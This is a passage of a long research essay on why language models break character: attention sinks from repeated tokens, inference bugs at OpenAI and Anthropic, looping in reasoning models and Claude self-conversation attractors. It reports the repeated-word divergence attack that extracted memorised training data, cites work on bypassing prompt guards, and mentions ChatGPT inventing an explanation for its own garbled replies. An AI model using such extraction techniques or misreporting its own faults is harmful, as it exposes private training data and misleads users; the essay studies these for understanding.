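The first token has a single attention share of 1, so the length is 1. If a token spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens and a = 0.5, the length is about 0.51. The difference is smaller in real networks, but in the same direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first layer's output had an average length of 0.87 at the first token and 0.59 at position 64.

Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* by making an ordinary token behave like a first token. In texts without an opening marker, they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself. The table gives the percentage of attention heads for which a position was a sink, meaning that it received more than 30% of the head's attention on average.

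| Model | First token | Sixteenth token, unchanged | Sixteenth token, attending only to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 0.7% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 92% | 0.1% | 74% |
| Qwen2-7B | 82% | 0% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 73% | 0% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3% | 4% | 15% |

Changing the first token's positional encoding had little effect, so most of these networks detect the first token by the absence of information mixed in from other tokens, not by its position. A long run of one token can imitate that absence.

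### Why a long run looks like a first token

A token deep inside a run attends to copies of the same token, and the average of identical vectors is that same vector. The first layer therefore gives it nearly the same output as a token standing alone. The neurons that enlarge the first token's vector also activate for the repeated tokens, which start to draw attention as if each were the first token in a text.

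Only the text before the run still sets these tokens apart, and its share of the attention shrinks as the run grows. If attention is spread evenly, 20 tokens of opening text receive 50% of it after 20 copies, 10% after 180 and 2% after 980.

Yona and colleagues prove that this difference vanishes in the limit. Let Sₙ be a sequence of k fixed opening tokens followed by n copies of a token x, and let S* be x alone. If T(S)ᵢ is the vector that the network T produces at position i, then

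lim ‖T(Sₙ)ₙ₊ₖ − T(S*)₁‖ = 0 as n → ∞

In words, the representation of the last copy converges to that of the token standing alone.

In a single layer, let A be the share of attention that the last copy of x gives to the opening text. The remaining 1 − A goes to copies of x, which all carry the same vector, so the output can differ from that vector by at most 2rA, where r is the greatest length a vector can have. No position can receive more than exp(δ)/n of the attention, where δ is a constant that depends on how widely the attention scores can vary. The opening text has k positions, so A is at most k·exp(δ)/n and the difference is at most 2rk·exp(δ)/n. Doubling the number of copies halves this limit.

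For deeper networks, Yona and colleagues argue that each further layer can enlarge the gap only by a fixed factor, so the gap still shrinks to zero. Their proof doesn't account for later layers also reading the earlier copies, which are further from the limit. The proof looks fixable, since the share of attention those early copies receive also shrinks toward zero.

The theorem doesn't give how many copies it takes to create a sink in a real network, and exp(δ) can be large. If the true first token attracts as much attention as 1,000 copies, it still receives half of the total attention after 1,000 copies. In experiments, the number needed ranged from 450 in LLaMA-1-7B to 4,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Some tokens in LLaMA-2 never became sinks.

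Kiya and colleagues' results help to explain why it takes so many repetitions. In sequences of 64 identical tokens, all positions had greatly enlarged vectors, but one different token near the start prevented this at the positions after it. The preventive effect was clear in three of their five models and weaker in Mistral and Pythia. A chat opens with many different tokens, so a run of one repeated word has to be long before it outweighs them.

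### Why the repetition stops

In GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, whose token probabilities OpenAI made available, the probability of repeating a word again fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 copies. Self-reinforcement should have made each further copy more likely. Nasr and colleagues saw this drop only with words that form a single token. When a word consisted of two or three tokens, the probability of repeating it stayed above 99% even after several thousand copies.

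They had no explanation for the difference, but the theorem suggests one. If the vector for the last copy resembles that of a token standing alone, it no longer carries information about the earlier copies or the opening text, and the copying circuits have nothing to match. A word of several tokens keeps different vectors in the mixture, so copying can continue. The sentences that Xu and colleagues repeated were also mixtures, which would explain why their probability levelled off instead of collapsing. This explanation goes beyond what Yona and colleagues tested.

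Setting these neurons to zero greatly reduced the enlarged vectors in LLaMA-1, LLaMA-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, both at the true first token and throughout the run of repeated tokens. This is good causal evidence that the same neurons produce the enlarged vectors in both places.

Switching the neurons off everywhere would also remove the normal sink, which seems necessary for fluent text. Yona and colleagues therefore designed a patch that leaves the neurons unchanged at the first token and holds them at an ordinary value at every other token. With the patch, scores on five standard benchmarks changed by between −1.83 and +0.97 percentage points across three models. The evidence that the patch keeps a model repeating as asked is weaker, because Yona and colleagues give examples rather than a measured success rate.

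### What shorter runs do to predictions

Two studies from 2026 show that repeated input changes predictions well before a run reaches hundreds of copies. Peng and colleagues repeated the first token of web texts up to eight times and measured the loss on the words that followed. In Llama-3.2-1B, eight copies of an ordinary token raised the loss from 3.32 to 3.66, so the typical probability of the correct next token fell by 29%. Eight copies of the marker that opens a text halved that probability. In Mistral, repeating ordinary tokens raised the loss by only 0.05.

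In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) repeated a noun up to 30 times and measured its probability in two places. Directly after the run, more copies made the noun more likely until the effect levelled off at about 20 copies. In a new clause after the run, the probability rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, it peaked at 0.22 after three copies and dropped to 0.07 after 30. All 13 models showed some decline from the peak, averaging between 14% and 73% per word.

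Replacing the noun with another repeated word pushed the noun's probability below 0.001, so its presence in the run mattered. But additional copies evidently don't strengthen the evidence that the noun belongs in the text. Wang does not claim that attention sinks cause the decline, and thirty copies are too few to test the theorem. The result shows that measuring only the next token, as most studies of self-reinforcement do, can miss a loss of influence elsewhere.

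### How a persona loses its context

In a chat, the opening text contains the system prompt, the user's request and the markers that cue the Assistant. Suppose one system prompt describes a helpful assistant and another a bad-tempered pirate, and the same long run of one repeated token follows each. By the theorem, both final vectors approach the vector for the repeated token alone, so they also approach each other. In the limit, the network predicts the same continuation for both characters, because the final vector no longer carries information about who is speaking or about the request to repeat the word.

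The weights have not changed, but the network is now continuing a document that seems to contain only one word. This fits ChatGPT's output, which included, for example, paragraphs from novels and complete poems when the repeated word was related to literature. The post-trained Claude model behaved similarly when it continued a bare request with notebook metadata, but its prompt had no chat markers, whereas ChatGPT's markers were present and had almost no influence.

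Marks and colleagues discuss the finding in an appendix on breaking character. They observe that a helpful person wouldn't respond to the request this way, and they describe the Assistant persona as "breaking down" while the network goes back to producing plausible text in some other voice. Yona and colleagues' mechanism supports this account of what the network does, but "breaking down" may mislead by suggesting damage to the character. If the mechanism is right, the Assistant is undamaged, and a new chat with an intact opening will produce it again.

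The return to a base model's behaviour may also be incomplete. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a set of dangerous instructions without any chat format, and it always changed the subject. Some effects of post-training therefore persist without the chat format. Yona and colleagues tested convergence with a short opening text rather than competing system prompts, so it is unclear how much of a persona would survive a long run.

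The memorised passages came from many kinds of document, and over 93% of them appeared only once, as one would expect from a predictor that has lost its context. The text that replaced the Assistant doesn't look like the work of a concealed speaker. This is weak evidence against hidden aims, though, because matching against web text would miss a message that the network had composed itself.

### From lost context to memorised text

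Losing the context explains why the Assistant's voice disappears, but not why the model then produces memorised text when it could just as well write something new. Nasr and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B also diverges after many repetitions, but without producing training data. Yona and colleagues say it remains unclear how attention sinks lead to leaked text. Their example, from the open model Pythia-12B, is a passage about 3D printing that resembles a web page in the training data. But the passage is a paraphrase, and most competent introductions to the subject would resemble that page.

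How much a model has memorised probably matters. Nasr and colleagues speculate that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same text many times, and they confirmed in open models that repeated training on the same data makes more of it extractable. When the chat model diverged, it produced memorised text about three times as often as the related Instruct model did when given random snippets to continue. A simple return to base-model behaviour wouldn't lead us to expect this difference, although the two models were given different prompts.

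Applying this explanation to ChatGPT is an inference, because Yona and colleagues could examine only open models. They also found that the details of the first layer's behaviour were specific to LLaMA-2. The abrupt fall in GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's probabilities is consistent with neurons that start to respond at some threshold, but only OpenAI could test this by switching such neurons off.

Later models can also diverge while leaking little training text. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) cites a test in which 44% of 3,750 outputs from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged, but only 0.35% of the diverging tokens were verbatim training text. The paper also reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash still diverged in 2025, while GPT-5-mini kept repeating.

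## When the software that picks tokens was faulty

ChatGPT probably stopped repeating a word because a long run of copies had dominated its context. A persona can also break down in an ordinary conversation if the software that runs the network is faulty. This happened to ChatGPT for several hours in February 2024 and to Claude for several weeks in 2025, and both developers explained what had gone wrong.

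### ChatGPT on 20 February 2024

That Tuesday, users began posting ChatGPT replies that had turned into gibberish. Griffin (2024), reporting for *The Independent*, described long nonsensical messages, unprompted mixtures of Spanish and English, and replies that worried users by suggesting ChatGPT was in the room with them. In an example from Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024), ChatGPT recommended a jazz album and then wrote "Happy listening" more than a dozen times.

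OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the failure to a bug introduced in an update. The company identified the problem seven minutes after announcing an investigation, and declared ChatGPT back to normal about seven and a half hours later. Language models handle tokens as numbers, and ChatGPT had been choosing "slightly wrong numbers". Neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated words, so a small error can produce nonsense. The errors occurred because the inference kernels, small programs that do a network's arithmetic on graphics processors, gave incorrect results on certain configurations of these chips.

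This leaves the exact fault unclear. The kernels may have drawn the wrong tokens from correct probabilities or computed the probabilities incorrectly. A participant in an online discussion, *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT*, compared the possible effect to a higher temperature. That fits the gibberish but not the jazz reply, since a higher temperature usually makes loops rarer. OpenAI's account doesn't give the share of replies affected.

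When one user complained that some of the text made no sense, ChatGPT replied with a three-paragraph apology in the same garbled style, according to the news site Daily Dot. It explained that "the cogs en la tecla might get a bit whimsical" when keeping the Spanglish lively. Many of the words were wrong, but the polite, eager manner was still the Assistant's. The network made up the explanation, because it had no information about the kernels. Its context was a conversation full of mixed Spanish and English, and it continued with an excuse that fit that conversation.

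### Claude in August and September 2025

Starting in August 2025, Claude's users noticed worse answers. On 17 September, Anthropic published a postmortem that attributed the problem to three separate faults that had overlapped. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the postmortem.

| Fault | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
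| Misconfigured servers made errors while generating tokens | Opus 4 and 4.1 | 25 to 28 August |
| The same misconfiguration | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug disrupted the selection of the most probable tokens | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

The routing fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August. That figure doesn't cover the faults in picking tokens. Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), gives their extent only as "some" requests.

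The misconfiguration put stray characters from other scripts into English replies. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* also mentions broken code. The compiler bug affected top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens before drawing one. Claude's servers used a faster, approximate version. If that version misses the most probable token, the sampler has to draw from less probable ones, even though the network's probabilities are correct.

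Anthropic's own checks didn't catch the problems right away. Meanwhile, users speculated that the company was throttling Claude or had quietly changed the models. They were right that quality had fallen, but the cause was bugs rather than a deliberate decision.

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, later had a smaller fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the choice of tokens to keep the output in a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those in the network's training data, and some replies then changed language mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In the published example, an English explanation of some code switches to Korean and continues with sensible advice about the same code.

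### How one wrong token spreads

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) studied how faults spread. They flipped single bits in three open models while the models answered questions. In long answers, a momentary fault generally had no further effect if it left the current token unchanged. If it changed the token, every later prediction was based on different text. Faults early in an answer were harder to recover from than later ones.

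Some tokens matter much more than others. In one mathematics problem, Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth step from the 4th to the 64th. Accuracy stayed near 100% at most of these steps but fell by up to 10% at two of them. They suggest that such steps produce tokens that the rest of the reasoning depends on, such as numbers used in a calculation.

The effect of a fault also depends on where in the network it occurs, because a fault close to the choice of token leaves the network little opportunity to correct it. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, found that the most sensitive component was the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into token scores. In the smallest Qwen3 model, over 18% of the errors that reached this layer changed the output, compared with generally under 2% for the layers that rescale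 internal values.

### Why the least likely tokens are unreliable

The training loss grows without limit as the probability of the correct token approaches zero, so training pushes the network to leave a little probability on every token. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, describe the network's resulting distribution P as a mixture:

P = λP* + (1 − λ)Q

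Here P* is the true distribution of next words, Q is a nearly uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary, and λ is close to 1. In this idealised model, a small probability is weak evidence of whether a token fits the text, because much of that probability may come from Q, which doesn't depend on meaning.

Hewitt and colleagues illustrate the danger with a much simpler model, which predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four in its training text. After they mixed in a uniform Q, a passage about a metabolic disorder turned into "McK 400 ruled restrainedcombeblow uncle cowork". Once the model drew a word that had never followed the preceding four, it had no counts for the new context and drew the next word from Q alone. A neural network can generalise to contexts it hasn't seen, so its text would probably degrade less abruptly.

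Even software without bugs adds some error. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. As a result, the same weights produce slightly different probabilities on different systems. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that if each token's score is off by at most a small amount ε, the logarithm of a token's probability p is off by at most about 2ε(1 − p). With ε = 0.1, a probability of 0.99 can change by about 0.2%, and a probability of 0.001 by about 20%. The rare tokens that the sampler draws also tend to be ones whose probability the error has inflated.

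### How errors accumulate over a reply

Because there are so many unlikely tokens, a small change in the sampling rule can have a large effect. Suppose a network has ten suitable next tokens that share 99.9% of the probability equally, and 50,000 unsuitable ones that share the other 0.1%. The table shows the effect of different temperatures on a 300-token reply.

| Temperature | Chance of an unsuitable token at each step | Chance that the reply contains none | Average number in the reply |
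|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.002% | 99.4% | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 74% | 0.3 |
| 1.2 | 1.3% | 2% | 3.9 |
| 1.5 | 15% | Practically zero | 44 |

The third column is the chance of a suitable token raised to the power 300. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula for the chance of completing a long task without a mistake. They point out that the formula assumes a constant error rate and no recovery.

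Either assumption can fail. For example, if one unsuitable token raises the chance of another from 0.1% to 2%, the average number at temperature 1 rises from 0.3 to about 1.1. Real networks drift in this direction. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) describes earlier findings that a model's predictions become more spread out, and its text quality falls, as its output grows longer. In tests on models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights, larger models accumulated error at a similar rate to smaller ones.

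Networks can also recover from a bad opening. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a model trained on Wikipedia an opening made of random words, and its continuation still had some basic structure of language. Continuations scored less than 1% better when the opening was human text instead of the model's own. On one of these scores, they did 6% to 10% better when the human text was in its original order instead of shuffled. So a network's ordinary errors may do little harm, while a faulty sampler can do much more. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) reports that at high temperatures, text went from nonsense to gibberish as it got longer, while at moderate ones it sometimes became readable again before decaying.

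Too little randomness leads to loops and too much leads to incoherence, and the change between them can be fairly sharp. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima, 2024) reports a boundary at a temperature of about 1 in Pythia models. Repetitive patterns persisted below that temperature however long the text became, and the text was incomprehensible above it. The output was most like human writing near the boundary, which is expected because training fits the network's probabilities at temperature 1.

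The boundary was absent at the start of training and appeared after about 128 steps, so it depends on what the network has learned. Temperature alone may not create such a boundary, because *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) found no clear transition in an artificial language.

### Whether the faults exposed anything hidden

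The words a user reads depend on the network, the context and the sampling rule. In the invented example, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.5 turns nearly flawless text into gibberish without changing the network's weights. The fault can therefore create a garbled reply that doesn't reveal anything already present behind the Assistant.

The network still supplied the probabilities, so these failures do reveal something about it. After the first wrong token, each prediction is the network's response to damaged text and reflects what it has learned. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, bit flips sometimes made a DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese. Random flips don't favor Chinese, but those two languages dominate the model's training text. The Korean reply from Codex likewise suggests that a network can stay on the subject and task while losing the language of the conversation.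 Both cases support the view that the predictor's mechanism is alien, since a person who misspeaks one word doesn't usually finish the sentence in another language.

The objection is weaker for ChatGPT's 2024 failure. If the kernels miscalculated the probabilities, the nonsense came from numbers the network's weights would not have produced on working software.

Neither incident is good evidence of alien aims, because the published replies don't point to any one outcome. A question about jazz led to wishes for happy listening, and a question about code led to programming advice in Korean. The replies about being in the room are more unsettling. But users shared screenshots of replies because the replies were strange, so the collection can't show how often such replies occurred or whether they had anything in common.

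The incidents are equally poor evidence that no such agent exists. A sampler that picks the wrong tokens would garble an agent's message as much as it garbles the Assistant's. The incidents also can't explain failures that occur when the software works properly, so those need separate evidence.

The two kinds of failure can look the same from outside. To find the faults in Codex, OpenAI built tools that traced individual conversations to the hardware that processed them. Anyone treating a strange reply as evidence about a network should first run the same weights on the same context on different machines and check whether the strange reply recurs.

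## Reasoning models that repeat the same steps

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they can loop there even when the sampler works correctly. The chain contains calculations, restatements of the question and words such as "Wait" that introduce a recheck. All of this stays in the context, so a model that is stuck soon predicts its next words from pages of unsuccessful reasoning.

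### Loops on competition problems

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues compared nine open reasoning models. Most were distilled, meaning that developers trained a student model on chains of thought from a stronger teacher model.

The researchers used 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They drew 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures, from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1. They counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. The threshold is strict because repeating expressions is normal in mathematics. A looser threshold, a sequence of 10 tokens appearing at least 10 times, flagged 49% of the greedy responses from the teacher QwQ-32B instead of 4%. Nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless.

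| Model | Greedy responses that looped |
|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B, student of QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B, student of QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |

Models usually looped more on harder problems. The smallest OpenThinker3 model looped on 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models instead looped more on easier problems, partly because they often repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" after finding the answer.

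Pipis and colleagues conclude from the gap between student and teacher that errors in learning are a key cause of looping. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher.

### When restating is easier than proceeding

In one AIME problem, the letters A to L are split into six pairs, each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and the words are sorted alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, but then kept restating that each word's letters are in alphabetical order, until it was repeating the same few phrases endlessly. It never reached the useful observation that no pair can have both letters from H to L.

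Pipis and colleagues cut this text off just before the final loop and had both models continue it. The student looped in all five of its greedy continuations, and the teacher looped in none of its five. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in one of the student's.

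They explain this kind of loop with a small theorem. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and restates something with probability 0.3. There are five equally common kinds of problem, each with a different right step, and the student can't tell them apart. Restating works the same way in all five.

For n kinds of problem and a probability p of restating, the student's average loss is

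L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σ log qᵢ

where q₀ is the probability that the student gives to restating and qᵢ the probability it gives to step i. The loss is lowest when q₀ = p and each qᵢ = (1 − p)/n. In the example, restating keeps its 0.3, while the 0.7 splits into five shares of 0.14. Putting the whole 0.7 on one step would give the right answer a probability of zero in the other four kinds of problem, which the training loss punishes without limit.

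Greedy decoding from the teacher takes the right step, because 0.7 is more than 0.3. Greedy decoding from the student restates, because 0.3 is more than 0.14. If restating leaves the student in the same state, it will restate again. This happens even though the student gives restating exactly the same probability as the teacher does. Restating would be the most likely choice with only three indistinguishable steps, and a harder decision has more of them.

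To test this, the researchers trained a transformer with about 85 million weights to write routes through small graphs. Each graph has a start, a junction and five arms, with the goal at the end of one arm. The training routes moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Choosing the correct arm at the junction is the only hard step to learn.

Under greedy decoding, the network often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of trials, compared with the 20% expected from picking an arm at random. With shorter arms, which made the choice easier to learn, the looping disappeared and accuracy was nearly perfect. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The researchers retrained the networks after a reader found a fault in how they had padded the training data. The fault didn't affect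 the AIME results.

### Mistakes that return with the same decision

A model can also repeat the same steps while continuing to work on a problem. Another AIME problem concerns eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. OpenThinker3-1.5B made an error that implied a last digit of zero, which is impossible. It went back to the divisibility rule five more times, and each time it made the same error and reached the same contradiction.

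The graph task reproduces this pattern when no step is hard to learn. In a second version, the training routes were equally likely to take each arm at every visit to the junction, and they returned to the start after a wrong arm. A perfect learner would give each arm a probability of 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were typically off by up to about 0.05.

These small errors did harm because they persisted instead of changing at random between visits. The most likely arm stayed the same across consecutive visits 80% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely arm, however small its lead, so the network kept going down the same one. On average, it entered the arm it visited most about 12 times per route, and it reached the goal in 44% of trials.

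Self-reinforcement could explain why an arm stays the most likely once the network has chosen it. But the second most likely arm also stayed the same 60% of the time, although greedy decoding doesn't select it. The errors therefore seem to come partly from what the network has learned about the graph, not only from its earlier choices. The researchers then trained a network on routes in which trying an arm lowered its probability by 0.1. This network never revisited an arm under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

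### Why a higher temperature hides the fault

Raising the temperature can help a model leave a loop, but it doesn't help the model identify the right step. The table shows the student from the five-step example at different temperatures, assuming that a wrong step leads back to the same decision and that repetition doesn't change the probabilities.

| Temperature | Chance of restating | Chance of the right step | Average number of tries |
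|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | Never succeeds |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 9.6 |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 6.5 |
| Teacher at 1 | 30% | 70% | 1.4 |

At a temperature of 1, the student no longer loops endlessly, but it still needs five times as many tries as the teacher. No temperature can raise the probability of the right step above one in six, because four wrong steps always remain equally likely.

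Raising the temperature works well against small errors but poorly against large ones. In a version of the graph task whose training routes sometimes explored wrong arms, the network's routes at temperature 1 averaged 67.4 in length, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. When the network made only small, recurring errors, the two lengths were almost equal, at 29.6 and 29.9.

Liquid AI's retraining of loop-starting tokens cut the loop rate of Qwen3.5-4B from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Before the retraining, an early version of the company's own model scored better on benchmarks at higher temperatures. Afterwards, both models did best at low temperatures and worse near 1. Evidently, randomness had seemed to help reasoning partly because it reduced loops.

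Removing the repetition doesn't always produce an answer. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* tests the same kind of retraining on Qwen3.5-4B, using 400 prompts chosen to provoke loops. The number of looping outputs fell from 181 to zero, but 113 of those 181 still ran to the length limit. *DeLoop* (2026) reports a similar result for agents, which act through a series of commands. Training an agent on its own repeated actions cut its loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%, but its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. In cases like these, the repetition looks more like a result of being stuck than the cause.

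### Loops of digits and loops of sentences

Duan and colleagues divide loops into two kinds. In a numerical loop, the model repeats a string of digits, typically during a long calculation such as finding a square root to hundreds of decimal places. In a statement loop, it repeats sentences, typically after several failed attempts at a problem. Their benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 tasks, 300 in arithmetic and 400 in puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.

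| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | Base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking | Reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

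Numerical loops occur in all types of model, while statement loops are rare outside reasoning models. This fits Pipis and colleagues' suggestion that chains of thought contain easy circular steps, such as restating and backtracking, more often than other training text does.

Duan and colleagues found no clear relation between model size and looping, and took this as a sign that limited capacity is not the cause. This seems to conflict with the other study, but Duan and colleagues' totals combine both kinds of loop. In the two families with three sizes of reasoning model, statement loops become rarer as size increases. In Qwen3, numerical loops become more common with size, which hides this decline in the totals. The results for statement loops are compatible with the idea that smaller models loop more because they have learned less well.

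Distillation alone doesn't determine the outcome either. A later DeepSeek student with 8 billion weights had statement loops on only 6.3% of tasks, fewer than the ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size.

### What happens before a loop, and whether it gives a warning

To see how statement loops begin, Duan and colleagues recorded the internal state of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek student model. They averaged the last layer's vectors over each sentence and sorted the sentences into 200 groups by similarity. In their example, the text was cycling through the same few groups well before the first exact repetition, repeating themes in different words.

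Words such as "But" and "Wait" also became more frequent shortly before a loop and drew more attention from later tokens. Duan and colleagues treat this shift in attention as a cause of the loop. But they compared 50 looping outputs with 50 normal ones, and the results would look the same if being stuck caused both the words and the loop. No single reflective word can explain many loops, since in Liquid AI's own model the most common token at the start of a loop was "the", at 11.4% of cases, and "Wait" accounted for 2.6%.

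Once exact repetition began, the network's uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero. The vectors for the same word in successive cycles became nearly identical, and a simple classifier distinguished looping states from normal ones with over 99% accuracy. These results are less informative than they sound, because repeated text gives the network nearly the same input each time.

Prediction is harder than recognition. The researchers used the classifier to give each sentence a score x and kept a running total:

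Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is set to the average score in normal text. The total grows over a run of suspicious sentences, but the effect of a single odd sentence soon fades. The system raises an alarm if the total stays above a threshold for several sentences.

Across eight models, this method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the exact repetition started, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal outputs. About half of the test outputs contained loops, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would if loops were rarer. If only 5% of outputs contained loops, a detector that caught 74% of them and had a false alarm rate of 28% would be right in about one alarm out of eight. That might justify an extra check that uses little compute, but not stopping the model's output.

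### Reports on models of 2026

*Jais 3* reports loop rates for six models, from 0.9 to 375 billion weights, at each stage of training. Fine-tuning on example answers, in which about half the text was reasoning, raised the average loop rate from 8.2% to 13.8%. At that stage, the smallest model looped on 31.1% of outputs and the largest on 5.4%. After training against loops and a round of reinforcement learning, the final models looped on 0.2% to 1.1%. The tests used temperatures from 0.1 to 0.6, below the recommended settings, to make loops more likely. These results show that post-training can both increase looping and nearly eliminate it.

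For the leading closed models, most of the evidence is indirect. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* warns that low temperatures can cause looping, particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. According to a post on Vincent Schmalbach's website, two newer models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, ignore the temperature a developer sets. If so, developers could not cause loops in these models by lowering it.

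Users still report repetition loops. In *GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex repeats the same project-specific status messages* (2026), a programmer saw the same two status lines several times in a row but couldn't tell whether the model or only the display was repeating them. A reply in another OpenAI forum thread, *What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?*, suggests that smaller models such as GPT-5.4-mini are more prone to loops. These anecdotes show that the problem persists, but not how common it is.

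### The persona's reasoning or the predictor's imitation

A chain of thought is usually in the first person, so a loop is naturally described as a character being stuck. This description fits the start of a loop fairly well, since people who can't see the next step of a proof also reread the question and go over what they already know. The teacher's text contains such moments, so a network trained on it will produce them too.

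But we can't use the character to explain why one model gets stuck and another doesn't. When student and teacher continued the same unfinished text about pairs of letters, only the student looped. The problem and the character's words so far were identical, and only the network differed. The student gave too little probability to any useful next step. It had learned the manner of careful reasoning, which is much the same in every problem, better than the content. In this sense, the loop occurs in the predictor's imitation of reasoning.

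The same process that produces the imitation also does the real reasoning. It had counted the pairings correctly a few paragraphs earlier. A good predictor can loop too. Later in the divisibility problem, the student got stuck listing sets of three digits that add up to 17, and all five of the teacher's greedy continuations from that point also looped. The teacher had escaped easily from an earlier point in the same response, and Pipis and colleagues suggest that the student's confused text had affected it.

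Imperfect learning explains why the student loops more than its teacher better than a hidden character does. The student learned from text by a teacher that seldom loops, so the teacher did not pass on the extra loops. A character that caused them would have to appear more often in smaller models, on harder problems and at lower temperatures. It would also have to exist in a network trained only on routes between numbered points. Imperfect learning accounts for all of this without added assumptions.

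The graph task is linked to real models only by resemblance, though. Nobody can list every possible next step in a real chain of thought, so the researchers couldn't directly check for the split into equal shares. Student models also start out as existing models, which may bring their own habits. As with GPT-2's loops, repeated steps don't rule out aims, but they would begin to suggest a purpose only if models repeated steps more often on some problems than on equally hard ones, depending on what the answer was for.

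## Two copies of a model left to talk to each other

A reasoning model in a loop keeps reading its own earlier text. Two copies of a model in conversation do something similar, because the same weights write both sides. The chat software presents each copy's messages to the other as if a user had typed them, so the text contains two Assistants and no human. These conversations often end in an attractor, a pattern that generation reaches from many starting points and then rarely leaves.

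### Spiritual bliss in Claude Opus 4

Anthropic described the best-known case in May 2025 in the Claude 4 system card, a report on the new models' behaviour and safety tests. Anthropic connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely and moved on to spiritual or poetic text. By turn 30, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. The card gives no exact percentage for this later stage.

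Anthropic also counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns.

| Word or emoji | Average per conversation | Conversations containing it | Most in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "consciousness" | 95.7 | 100% | 553 |
| "dance" | 60.0 | 99% | 531 |
| "eternal" | 53.8 | 99.5% | 342 |
| "love" | 52.8 | 95% | 411 |
| Spiral emoji | 15.0 | 16.5% | 2,725 |

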